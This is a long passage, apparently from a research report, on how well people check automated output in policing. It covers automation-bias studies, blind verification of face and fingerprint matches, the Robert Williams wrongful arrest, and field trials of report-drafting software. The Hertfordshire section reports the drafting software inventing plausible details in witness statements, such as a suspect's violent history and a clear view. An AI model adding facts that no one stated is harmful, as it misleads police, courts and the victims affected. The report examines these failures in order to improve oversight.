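Professional pilots made similar mistakes. On simulated flights, a warning system falsely signaled an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Aviation Today reported that almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Their failure to check, even though they knew they should, is a problem for any policy that relies on telling officers to verify a draft.

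The comparison with police reports has limits. The students had to watch several things at once, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if they did nothing, whereas an officer can stop, reread a sentence and replay the recording. But the students could check the aid by glancing elsewhere on the same screen, while an officer has to search the recording for the right passage. A draft that leaves out a bruise is like the aid failing to announce an event, and nothing in the text prompts the officer to look for the injury.

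### Signatures, warnings and a second person

Holding officers accountable by having them certify reports may not be enough to make them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and varied how much the pilots would have to account for their actions. The demand for accountability made no significant difference to their performance.

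Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, so careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The pattern doesn't show that a department can create the feeling by adding a line of text above the signature. In a study of hiring decisions described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that they were responsible for the final choice did not help either.

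Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" signals that had not been there. An officer explaining on the witness stand why he or she accepted a false sentence in the draft could make the same honest mistake and describe hearing words that are not on the recording.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants training about automation bias. The trained participants followed fewer false instructions but still missed as many unannounced events. If the same is true of police reports, a course on AI errors might teach officers to challenge false statements in a draft but do little to help them notice omissions.

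Crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss an unannounced event or follow a false instruction. This resembles the last row of the hypothetical table on supervisor checks, in which authors relax because a sergeant will also read the report, though the experiment does not establish that crew members relaxed because they had a partner. Because the crew members worked side by side with the same aid, the result applies less to a sergeant who reviews a report later with the footage, or to a second examiner who compares fingerprints without knowing the first one's answer.

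BrainFacts reports that people in the hiring research made better use of the AI when it rated candidates on several separate factors instead of giving them a single score. Drafting software could similarly link each sentence of a report to the moment in the recording that supports it. An officer could then check each claim separately, and a sentence with no link would stand out, but the links would not reveal what the draft had left out.

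### Doctors who review machine output

In their review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) note that research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces is still limited. Medicine offers some of the closest comparisons, because doctors, like police officers, remain responsible for what they approve.

In a 2023 study that BrainFacts describes, 40 clinicians checked knee scans for ligament tears with and without help from AI. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors, or slightly under 2% of all readings, to automation bias. As in the flight simulator, the machine improved overall performance but was implicated in many of the remaining errors.

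Reading a scan is closer to judging an automated match than to checking a draft. Replies to patients are more like police reports, because in some health systems AI drafts the reply and the doctor edits and sends it. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers studied 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at a large rural health system. They built a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real ones and used it to evaluate drafts from widely available models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

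This kind of comparison can find weaknesses in the drafts on a larger scale than a panel of 24 or 92 reviewers could. Researchers also have real replies to compare the drafts with, which is an advantage over the police studies. But a difference from a doctor's reply is not always an error, since two good doctors may answer the same message differently. The comparison also doesn't measure how many of a draft's faults a busy doctor would catch before sending the reply.

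## Second checks of automated face and fingerprint matches

Two people who check a face or fingerprint match can work separately, unlike the two-person crews in the flight simulator, and the second need not know what the first concluded. Researchers have tested this kind of independent review more thoroughly than any check of a machine-written draft. Most of the experiments date from 2011 to 2020, so they are better evidence about human examiners than about current software.

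### From a search to a lead

The software searches for an unknown face or fingerprint, called the probe, by converting it into a numerical code, comparing that code with the codes of stored images and ranking the most similar images. Any list it returns has a top candidate, even if the right person is not in the database.

Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner with the Michigan State Police, described the next stage in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). Her system's search of the state's driving-licence photographs and mugshots returned either 243 candidates or none, and its search of an FBI database returned either 50 or none. She compared candidates with the probe image one at a time, using features such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose, the edges of the lips and the ears. The person was usually among the first 25 candidates when the probe was very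 clear, but she typically went on to 150 when it was poorer.

The ranking influenced which faces she examined. She wrote up a comparison only if it produced a lead, so a later reviewer could read her reasons for choosing one face but not for rejecting the others.

Fingerprint examiners work in four steps, which *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* calls analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner first studies the crime-scene mark by itself and decides whether it shows enough detail to be useful. The examiner then compares it with a candidate's print and concludes that the two came from the same finger, that they did not, or that the comparison is inconclusive. In the last step, a second examiner checks the result.

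Studying the mark alone matters because it is often smudged, while the candidate's print is clear. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* warns that examiners tend to work backwards from the clear print and may "confirm" features that the mark does not contain.

### Blind verification

In blind verification, the second examiner receives the images without the first examiner's conclusion, which would give them an answer to confirm or reject. Ideally, the second examiner also knows nothing else about the suspect, since *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found that background information can influence face comparisons too.

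If a laboratory sends only its matches for verification, every verifier knows that the first examiner found a match. To keep verification blind, the laboratory has to mix in pairs that the first examiner rejected or could not decide on.

*Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) provided the main evidence for blind verification. In the study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Five examiners matched prints from different people, and the overall rate of false matches was 0.1%. Wrong exclusions were far more common, at 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of examiners made at least one.

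The team then looked at what other participants had concluded about the same pairs without knowing the first examiner's answer. A second examination of this kind would have caught all of the false matches and most of the false exclusions. This is encouraging, but there were only a handful of false matches, and the examiners knew they were taking part in a test. The study also had no verifiers who knew the first answer, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from hiding that answer and how much from having a second examiner.

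A follow-up study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs each that they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". Because examiners changed about one in ten of these decisions, a disagreement between two examiners does not prove that the first was wrong. A laboratory needs a rule for handling such disagreements, such as sending the pair to a third examiner.

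Palm prints show the same imbalance between the two errors. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* summarises a study of 226 examiners that found a false-match rate of 0.7% and a false-exclusion rate of 9.5%. Examiners apparently would rather risk missing a true match than accusing the wrong person. But a missed match can also harm an innocent suspect if the print would have pointed to someone else, and a second check that covers only matches will not find that error.

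The order of the candidates also affects examiners. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) changed the order in 3,680 computer-generated lists and gave them to 23 fingerprint examiners as part of their normal casework. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. They were also more likely to make a false match with that print, even when the right one was further down the list, and how often they missed the right print depended on its position. A second examiner who receives the list in the same order could make the same mistake.

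The fingerprint service described in *Toward better AFIS practice* already hides candidates' names from its examiners. It is considering also hiding the similarity scores and shuffling the list, though the article calls for more research first. An examiner like Coulson can stop after 25 faces only because the software lists the likeliest ones first, so shuffling the whole list would mean checking more faces. One compromise would be to let the software choose the 25 and then shuffle those.

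### How well people check face candidates

Unlike fingerprint examiners, many of the people who check face-recognition results are not specialists. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested staff of the Australian passport office on lists like those they saw at work. Each list showed an applicant's photograph and eight faces that software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or decide it was absent.

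Staff who reviewed such lists as one part of their job answered 48.1% correctly, despite an average of eight years' service. Untrained students and members of the public did about as well, at 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners answered 69.1% correctly. Length of service made no difference among either the reviewers or the specialists, but individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. A police department that needs a second reviewer would therefore do better to test candidates than to pick the longest-serving one.

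The specialists missed the right face as often as everyone else, but they chose a wrong one less often, which protects innocent people. This skill matters more as databases grow, because a search of a million photographs turns up closer lookalikes than a person could find by hand.

Police examiners may be more or less accurate than these figures. They usually have more than 18 seconds, but they often work with stills from shop cameras instead of passport photographs. White and colleagues also expected people to find fewer matches in real passport work, where fraud is rare and almost every list contains only strangers.

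Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested what happens when a reviewer already knows somebody else's answer. They asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers saw a label with each pair, stating that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. Half of these volunteers saw one label on a given pair and the other half saw the opposite label, so the labels did not help them find the right answer.

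| What the label stated | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers wanted to see before calling two faces the same, but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell faces apart. A label from a person swayed the volunteers as much as a label from a computer, even though more of them distrusted other people's judgement than distrusted the computer's. This suggests that hiding the software's ranking from a second examiner is not enough if the examiner still learns what a colleague decided.

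Suppose 1,000 wrong candidates reach a second reviewer who performs like these volunteers. A reviewer who has been told "same person" would approve 250 of them, and a blind reviewer would approve 190. Blind review would catch 60 more errors, but most would remain because the comparison is difficult. The gap of 60 is also uncertain, because the experiment showed a difference between the two labels more clearly than a difference between a label and no label. A lookalike who fooled the first examiner is also more likely than average to fool the second.

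Telling reviewers to disregard an earlier answer does not stop it from influencing them. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) used labels that were right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and unresolved on the rest. People followed the labels even when told to ignore them. Fysh and Bindemann concluded that overruling a wrong answer is harder than reaching the right one alone. This is a good reason to withhold the first answer from reviewers.

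Newer experiments use more accurate software. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave people the real output of a system that made no errors on the test. Every participant still got at least one pair wrong, even though they had seen the system's correct answer. This is the best argument against relying on human review, but the system only had to compare two photographs. In a police search, the person may not be in the database, and then every candidate is wrong.

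Compared with people who saw a similarity score, those who saw only the system's yes-or-no decision leaned towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people rely more on the software when they have to hurry, as a second examiner with a long queue often will. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making* (2025) found that bias in simulated searches changed how people perceived the faces as well as which one they chose. A verifier may therefore honestly report a likeness that they see partly because of the first answer.

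### The European two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a second check of some biometric identifications. It covers systems that identify people from biometric data without their active involvement, typically at a distance, such as a face search on camera footage. According to the text that the compliance-software company Bluenote Logic reproduces, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

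The word "separately" could mean that each person reaches a conclusion alone, or that the second signs after reading the first one's conclusion. The paragraph does not require the first conclusion to be hidden from the second person, and Howard and colleagues' results suggest that whether it is hidden will affect how many false matches go undetected.

The rule requiring a second check also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police can use this exception only if a law provides for it. A government might want one for cases such as a night search for an abducted child when only one trained examiner is on duty. But the exception applies where a false match is most likely to get someone locked up. A narrower version could have let police act on one person's check in an emergency and required the second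 check soon afterwards.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to remote biometric identification.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A detective sent a still from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search in March 2019 produced an expired driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams as a lead. According to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, the report on the search carried a warning in bold capitals that the result was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

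Detectives put Williams's current licence photograph in a six-photo lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor for Shinola, who picked him. Officers arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for 30 hours. He had been nowhere near the shop. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by his lawyers, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face-recognition match.

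The case appeared to have passed several checks: an examiner had compared the faces, a witness had identified the suspect, and a magistrate had approved the warrant. But the witness, a contractor, was not in the shop on the day of the theft and had seen only the same poor footage. Like the software, she could only compare an image of the thief with a set of photographs and choose the closest.

In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), Williams also alleges that police had told her the lead came from face recognition and that she looked at a still from the video while choosing from the photographs. He alleges that the detective in charge stood a few feet behind the officer who showed them to her. Detroit settled without admitting liability, so no court ruled on these details.

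An identification by a witness who had seen the thief in person would have been better, but still weaker than it looked. If an innocent man is in a lineup of six equally similar faces, a witness who guesses will pick him one time in six. Here, software had searched a state's photographs for a face resembling the thief's, and the other five people were only fillers, so the man the software chose was likely to stand out. Williams's lawyers call this a "rigged lineup" in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024).

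Independent confirmation has to come from evidence that the software did not select. Police could have asked where Williams was at the time of the theft. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit. Police also had a number plate that they linked to the thief, and it had no connection with Williams.

### What Detroit changed

Ed White reported for the Associated Press in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024) that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The city also accepted new rules, which are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The court can enforce the rules until June 2028.

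| The Williams investigation, according to his complaint | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police ran a face search for a shoplifter | Police may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions |
| The witness had seen only the video | Only a person who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup |
| Police based the lineup on the software's lead | A supervisor must first confirm that there is independent, reliable evidence against the suspect |
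| The detective in charge was in the room | An investigator who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs, one at a time |
| Police told the witness about the face search | Police may not tell the witness |
| The lead and the lineup supported the warrant | Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders |

The examiner's report must now state how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database, and when each was taken. In Williams's case, the detective would have learned from this that the search had matched an expired licence photograph and, according to the complaint, had not matched the current one. Police must give the report to prosecutors whenever they bring charges. They also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that rested only on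 a lead, or on a lead and a lineup.

The rules for checking the match itself are less strict. An examiner who finds a lead must "corroborate" it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all three sign. Detroit's police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that the policy they wrote after the arrest included "three independent sign offs". But the directive does not bar the second examiner from knowing the first one's choice, and the form has all three names on the same page as the proposed match.

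Detroit requires a blind procedure when a witness looks at photographs but not when a second examiner does. It could make the second check blind with little extra work by giving the second examiner the probe image and a shuffled set of candidates, without marking the one the first examiner chose. The second check also applies only to leads, so if the first examiner misses the right face, no second examiner looks and the detective learns only that the search found nothing.

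### What carries over to drafted text

A problem similar to the one with the Williams lineup can arise in report writing. Axon's software can draft a report from other officers' footage, so two officers may file reports based on the same recording and the same faulty transcript. If both reports contain the same misheard threat, the second does not confirm the first. An officer who agrees with a draft after reading it does not confirm it either, because the officer's memory may come from the draft. A prosecutor who wants confirmation needs to know what each account was based on.

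Just as a fingerprint examiner studies the mark before seeing the candidate's print, a reviewer could also listen to the important part of a recording and note what was said before reading the draft. This resembles Stanley's proposal that officers give their own account first. Hiding the author's approval from the reviewer should also help, because a sergeant who sees a signed certification already knows the first reviewer's answer.

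A reviewer of a machine-drafted report cannot work fully blind, because checking the draft requires reading it. The nearest equivalent would be to have a second person write a report from the recording and then compare it with the draft. That would take far too long for every report, but a department could do it for a small sample.

Examiners who disagree about a blurred face may never learn who was right. A third opinion is less useful for text, because readers who disagree about a draft can usually replay the recording.

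Error rates from checks of face and fingerprint matches do not apply to the review of written reports. A person checking a match has to answer one question with a few possible answers, while a person reviewing a report may have to check 50 statements that can each be wrong in a different way, and the report may also leave something out.

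## Field trials, evaluations and interviews

Police departments usually buy drafting software to save time, and most field studies have measured how long reports take. These results also matter for review, because careful checking takes time. If officers finish reports faster with the software, the drafts may be good or the officers may be skimming them, and completion times alone are not enough to tell which.

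### The Manchester trial

The best evidence on report-writing time comes from a trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. In 2024, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers there to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The officers filed 755 reports during the trial. The team had registered its main analysis in advance, so it could not pick whichever method gave the most striking result.

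Officers in the Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video. The training taught them to describe aloud what they saw and did, and repeatedly stressed that they had to check each draft and remove anything false. They also had to open the report in the department's records system before requesting a draft, which let the team time each report from when the officer opened it to when they sent it for review. That period includes checking the draft, data entry and any interruptions.

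The table shows the results in minutes. The ranges, calculated from the team's standard errors, show how large a saving or loss would still fit the data.

| Reports included | Average without the software | Estimated effect of the software | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111.3 | 29.7 shorter | 107 shorter to 48 longer |
| Without the longest 5% | 47.0 | 2.9 longer | 4 shorter to 10 longer |
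| Under four hours | 50.6 | 2.1 longer | 6 shorter to 10 longer |
| Under one hour | 30.4 | 0.4 longer | 3 shorter to 4 longer |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The range for the apparently large saving in the first row is too wide to be of much use, apparently because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. The team had expected to be able to detect a ten-minute saving, assuming that report times would have a standard deviation of about 47 minutes. In the trial, the standard deviation was around 519 minutes. The team calls the study well powered, but that is doubtful for the full set of reports.

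The estimates in the other rows are more precise, and they are consistent with a saving of at most a few minutes. But these rows select reports by how long they took, which the software may itself have changed. If it cut some 70-minute reports to 50 minutes, those reports would enter the under-an-hour group and make the software look slower in that group.

Another analysis by the team avoids this problem by keeping every report and measuring the effect as a percentage. It found a reduction of about 2%, with a range from roughly 20% shorter to 20% longer. A modest reduction is therefore possible, but not one close to the 82% Axon had advertised.

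The team also examined 6,084 reports from a full year to see whether times fell more among officers who received the software than among those who did not. This comparison accounts for any lasting difference in speed between the two groups. The team again found no significant effect. The analysis appears in the same paper and covers the same department, so it is a check on the trial's result rather than a second trial.

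Adams and colleagues offer two explanations. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, so a machine draft may not save them much typing. Officers also have to enter details of every person and piece of property themselves, because Draft One does not do this. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant who worked on the study, thinks verifying and correcting the drafts also took time.

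The trial timed whole reports, so it did not test these explanations. A 45-minute report could include one minute or 15 minutes of checking. The team did not measure accuracy either, so the trial does not show whether the checking worked.

### What officers and supervisors believed

After the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed patrol officers and supervisors in the same department (*Writing at the speed of hype*, 2025). Among officers who had used the software, 48% said it saved them time.

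Adams told RTI International that this was "empirically not true" and attributed the belief to confirmation bias, because officers needed the tool to save time and had heard that it would. Barter, by contrast, told Proof News that the software leaves officers with "a lot less thinking to do", which feels like saving time. If he is right, the tool did help officers, but by making the work easier rather than faster. That could weaken the author check, since an officer who finds the work easier may also think less about whether the draft is true.

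Some of the 48% may have been correct. An average effect near zero could mean that the software made no difference to anyone, or that it helped some officers and slowed others down. To find out, researchers would have to compare each officer's answer with that officer's own times before and after getting the software.

The survey gives some support to Adams's view. Ratings of the software's usefulness, speed and effect on quality did not differ significantly between officers who had used it and those who had not. Using it apparently did little to change officers' expectations, although a survey of one patrol division could miss a moderate difference.

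Supervisors in Manchester reported improvements in quality, completeness and writing efficiency, but supervisors who rated reports blind in the later experiment saw no gain in quality. Manchester's supervisors had a list of the officers due for training, so their hopes for the software may have influenced their opinions. But they also knew these officers' earlier work and could have noticed real progress that an outsider would miss.

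The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) refers to two randomized studies that did not find the time savings early adopters report. The two appear to be a single experiment, the Manchester trial and its follow-up survey. Departments elsewhere may get different results, especially if they use fewer templates.

### Time savings elsewhere

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One in 2024. Their deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings but did not find them. According to EFF, the deputy chief explained that the time officers spent reviewing reports cut into the time they saved by generating them. Officers also had to add what they had seen but not said aloud.

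Axon told Proof News that its figures reflect the experience of many agencies, and that Draft One saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 incident reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report, far more than most of the Manchester estimates. The advertised 82% came from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, and Adams considers it flimsy because it rests on officers' own estimates. Such estimates may be unreliable, since officers surveyed in Manchester reported savings that the timestamps did not confirm.

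The conditions in which officers use the software may explain some of the differences between departments. The ACLU cites customer reports that Axon's product performs worse with longer interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and loud surroundings. A department that used it mainly for theft reports taken in quiet places could save time even if another department did not.

Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) relays emails that Forbes obtained from police in Lafayette, Indiana, after the department had tested Axon's newer product, Form One, for seven months. Form One got names and number plates wrong even when someone had stated them clearly in the footage. One officer wrote that a simple form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the errors. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the tool and that its experience did not indicate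 what the final version would be like.

These complaints are about lost time, but they also show officers finding errors. A wrong number plate is easier to catch than a false sentence in a long narrative, because the officer knows which car was involved and has only one short field to check. An officer who misses a false sentence spends no time correcting it, and so has no reason to make this kind of complaint.

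All of these tests took place while the software was new. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, told RTI International that he worries, like Atstupenas, about officers growing complacent. If he is right, a department may start to save time after a year or two, when its officers have begun to check less. It would need to measure accuracy as well as time before calling those savings a success.

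### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire Constabulary, a police force north of London, tested software that drafts witness statements. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the first version, called ADA. Officers used it after interviewing victims of domestic abuse by video link.

ADA transcribes the audio after the interview and usually drafts a statement in two or three minutes. The officer corrects the draft, then goes through it with the witness until both agree on the text, and the witness signs electronically. One officer was confident that a final statement should never misrepresent the witness, because the officer and the witness both read it.

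Witnesses in Hertfordshire are valuable reviewers because they can object to the contents of their own statements, whereas people quoted in an American police report do not normally see it before it is filed. But Walley and Glasspoole-Bird did not interview any witnesses and had no statements from cases then going through the courts, so they could not establish how closely witnesses read or how many errors survived both readings. Someone who has just described being attacked may be too tired to question a detail in a polished statement.

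The force expected officers to stay in contact with the witness until the statement was signed, but officers often ended the call after the interview and finished the statement later. An officer who found a doubtful sentence while editing had to call the witness back or rely on memory.

Drafting after the interview also makes omissions harder to repair. An officer who writes during the conversation notices gaps and can ask about them straight away. One officer worried that colleagues who first saw the text after the interview would not have asked the right questions.

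#### Errors and fabrications

Early drafts picked up background noise and replaced swear words with asterisks, although a witness statement should give an offender's words in full. Random words also appeared, including "Akhilesh Yadav", the name of an Indian politician. The developers fixed these faults quickly, but new ones emerged, which they traced to their code changes. A force that tests a product only before buying it could miss errors that come with a later update.

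Officers would easily spot a politician's name in a statement about domestic abuse. The more plausible fabrications are a greater danger. Besides the woman's invented height and hair colour, the force's error log included these:

- One statement described a man as tall and stocky, with a known history of violence. None of this was in the interview.
- Another stated that the weather was clear and nothing had blocked the witness's view.
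- A third dated a threat to around 18:00 about two weeks earlier, although the witness had given no time.

The software apparently supplied details that a good statement often contains, so a reviewer checking for completeness might welcome them. They could also be material errors. An invented history of violence could influence how police assess the risk to a victim, and an invented claim that a witness had a clear view could make a weak identification look strong.

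Walley and Glasspoole-Bird report that fabrications became rarer as the developers improved the software. They still consider subtle errors the biggest risk, because a hurried officer may miss them and the check relies partly on the interviewer's memory. The log does not establish how common fabrications were, because it contains only those that somebody noticed.

#### The witness's own words

A witness statement is supposed to use the witness's own words. Officers complained that ADA used words the witness had not said, such as "insidious". If a witness speaks very differently in court, the defence may ask who wrote the statement.

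Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared 14 machine drafts with eight statements written by officers. The officers' statements had more than twice as many grammatical errors but were easier to read, averaging 63.1 on a readability scale, compared with 53.1 for the machine drafts. The machine drafts had shorter sentences but longer words, and linguistic software classed them as academic prose six times as often as the officers' statements.

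Most of these statements describe different incidents, so some of the differences may come from the cases or the officers. The samples came from test transcripts and a few closed cases, and they do not show how a machine draft reads after an officer and a witness have corrected it.

A few pairs come from the same interview and allow a more direct comparison. These are some of the differences in one anonymised pair:

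| Subject | Software's draft | Officer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the assault | A Sunday morning | Sunday 18 February 2024 |
| What led to it | The man was angry that the witness had locked a phone | The witness had refused to give him more money |
| The assault | He attempted to strangle the witness | He put his hands around the witness's neck but did not squeeze |
| The emergency call | He took the phone and ended the call | He knocked the phone out of the witness's hand |

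Walley and Glasspoole-Bird cite the emergency call as the type of detail that matters and doubt that an officer under time pressure would check it. The difference in what led to the assault seems at least as important, because it changes the man's motive. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird suggest that half the machine text might need rewriting.

However, the officer may have misheard the witness or tidied up the account, so the force would have to compare both versions with the recording to find out which is right.

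#### The effect on time

The force's data show that officers took longer when they used ADA. For calls that led to an investigation, the video call was six minutes longer and administrative work took 48 minutes longer. For calls that did not involve a crime, the increases were two and 12 minutes. Overall, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected an extra 18.5 minutes per incident, or between 43 and 67 minutes per shift.

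The overall average understates the extra time for investigations, where a statement is most likely. Only about 11% of the video calls needed a statement, so the average is much closer to the 14 extra minutes for non-crime calls than to the 54 for investigations.

These figures are less reliable than Manchester's. Few incidents involved ADA, incidents were not randomly assigned to it, and the officers were helping to develop the product while they used it. The administrative time is not broken down, so it is unclear how much of it officers spent checking. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird suggest that the longer calls could be a good sign if officers were taking more care to obtain all the relevant information.

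The data also leave out some of the work. Interviewees described a further, unofficial check by other officers before the file went to prosecutors. Officers also have to tell prosecutors about earlier versions of the transcript and statement. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimate that this adds three or more documents per case.

#### What users reported

Most of the officers who had used ADA felt that it made preparing statements faster. As in Manchester, their impression did not match the recorded times. But the evaluation included interviews with only three of them, and their experiences varied. One, who has dyslexia, reported "huge" time savings. Another took longer to fix a disjointed draft for a complicated case than to write the statement without AI.

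Some officers valued the software because it let them look at the witness instead of typing and left them more attention for their questions. One officer was not convinced, saying that engagement had not been a problem before and asking whether any witness had complained about a lack of eye contact.

Interviewees agreed that only experienced officers should use ADA, because they know what evidence an offence requires. This makes it harder for the force to decide who should use it, because officers who struggle with writing gain the most. Experienced officers who write well gain the least, and some spend longer correcting the draft than they would have spent writing it themselves. An officer who struggles with writing may still be good at spotting false statements, since someone with dyslexia can have years of experience, but a recruit who writes poorly may also not know what is missing.

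For the second version, users asked for a page where officers could check the people, places and times before the software drafted anything. Officers could then correct a wrong name once instead of searching for it in several documents. They would still have to check the finished statement, because the software could add a false detail while writing it.

### What Draft One leaves for an auditor

Neither Manchester nor Hertfordshire produced a detection rate for the author check, and an auditor would need the first drafts to estimate one. In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and records from dozens of police agencies. It found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. EFF opposes police use of AI to write reports, but Axon has confirmed that the draft disappears.

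EFF found no function for listing every report that involved Draft One or every officer who had used it. An auditor had to open the logs of individual officers or reports, unless the agency put a searchable notice in its reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, included one and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Lafayette's police had no such notice and told EFF they could not produce a list. Axon kept track internally and exported the information for police in Frederick, Colorado, when they needed it to answer a records request.

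| What an auditor might ask | What EFF found available in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Which reports involved Draft One? | A text search if the agency required a notice, otherwise individual logs |
| Did the officer request a draft and sign the statement? | Yes, in the logs |
| What did the officer change? | No record |
| Did a false sentence come from the software or the officer? | Only the officer's recollection |
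| Did repeated requests produce different drafts? | No record |

If the agency had kept the recording, an auditor could still compare it with the filed report and count the remaining errors. But if a report had no errors, the auditor could not tell whether the officer had corrected a bad draft or the software had made no mistakes. Generating a new draft from the same audio would not settle the question, because it might differ from the one the officer saw.

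An Axon director defended deleting the drafts by noting that officers who use a word processor do not have to save every draft. EFF replies that the officer writes all of those drafts, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of an officer and a company's product. EFF's distinction matters more for an audit, because the purpose is to separate the software's errors from the officer's.

Safeguards inside the software need checking too. Axon told the Frederick police that, on at least three occasions, a bug had let officers bypass the software's protections against submitting unread drafts. A department that relied on those protections would not have learned of the failure by reading its reports.

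EFF's findings describe Draft One in 2025, before California's retention requirement took effect. When it took effect, San Francisco police were piloting Draft One for citations and lower-level cases, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). If they use Axon's optional setting for keeping drafts, an auditor there could make the comparison that EFF found impossible.

### Who checks accuracy after filing

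Few departments seem to have a routine for such comparisons. In a 2025 study of seven agencies, none had a set schedule for accuracy audits. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* covers how agencies manage AI in general, not drafting software specifically. It found that 61% of agencies had a person or committee in charge of AI, but fewer had decided what to do when an output is wrong. It also found that 44% of agencies had given nobody any AI-specific training.

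One exception is a department whose chief, Redfearn, told the COPS Office that it planned to compare reports with camera footage every month and have supervisors check that each report matched what could be seen. He gave no sample size or limit on errors. Without a limit, a department could find the same faults every month and keep using the software unchanged.

Software might reduce the work of reviewing the footage. Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body Worn Camera Review Technology* describes a randomised trial of a Truleo product at three Arizona agencies. Focus groups with 78 officers and 15 sergeants in Arizona were probably part of this project. The product analyses footage to measure things like officers' professionalism and civilians' compliance, so opinions about it are not evidence of how well officers check machine drafts. A high professionalism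 score also would not show that the officer's report was accurate.

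## Cases in which false machine output got through or was caught

A police force that does not audit its reports learns of an error only if someone happens to notice it. The best-documented example comes from Birmingham, where West Midlands Police told a council safety group about a football match that never took place. The police inspectorate and a parliamentary committee both investigated, so readers can trace how the error got past each person who could have stopped it.

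### The match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council's safety advisory group advises on safety at sports grounds after hearing from the police and other bodies. On 16 October, it followed the police's recommendation and decided that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their intelligence in writing so that the group could reconsider on 24 October.

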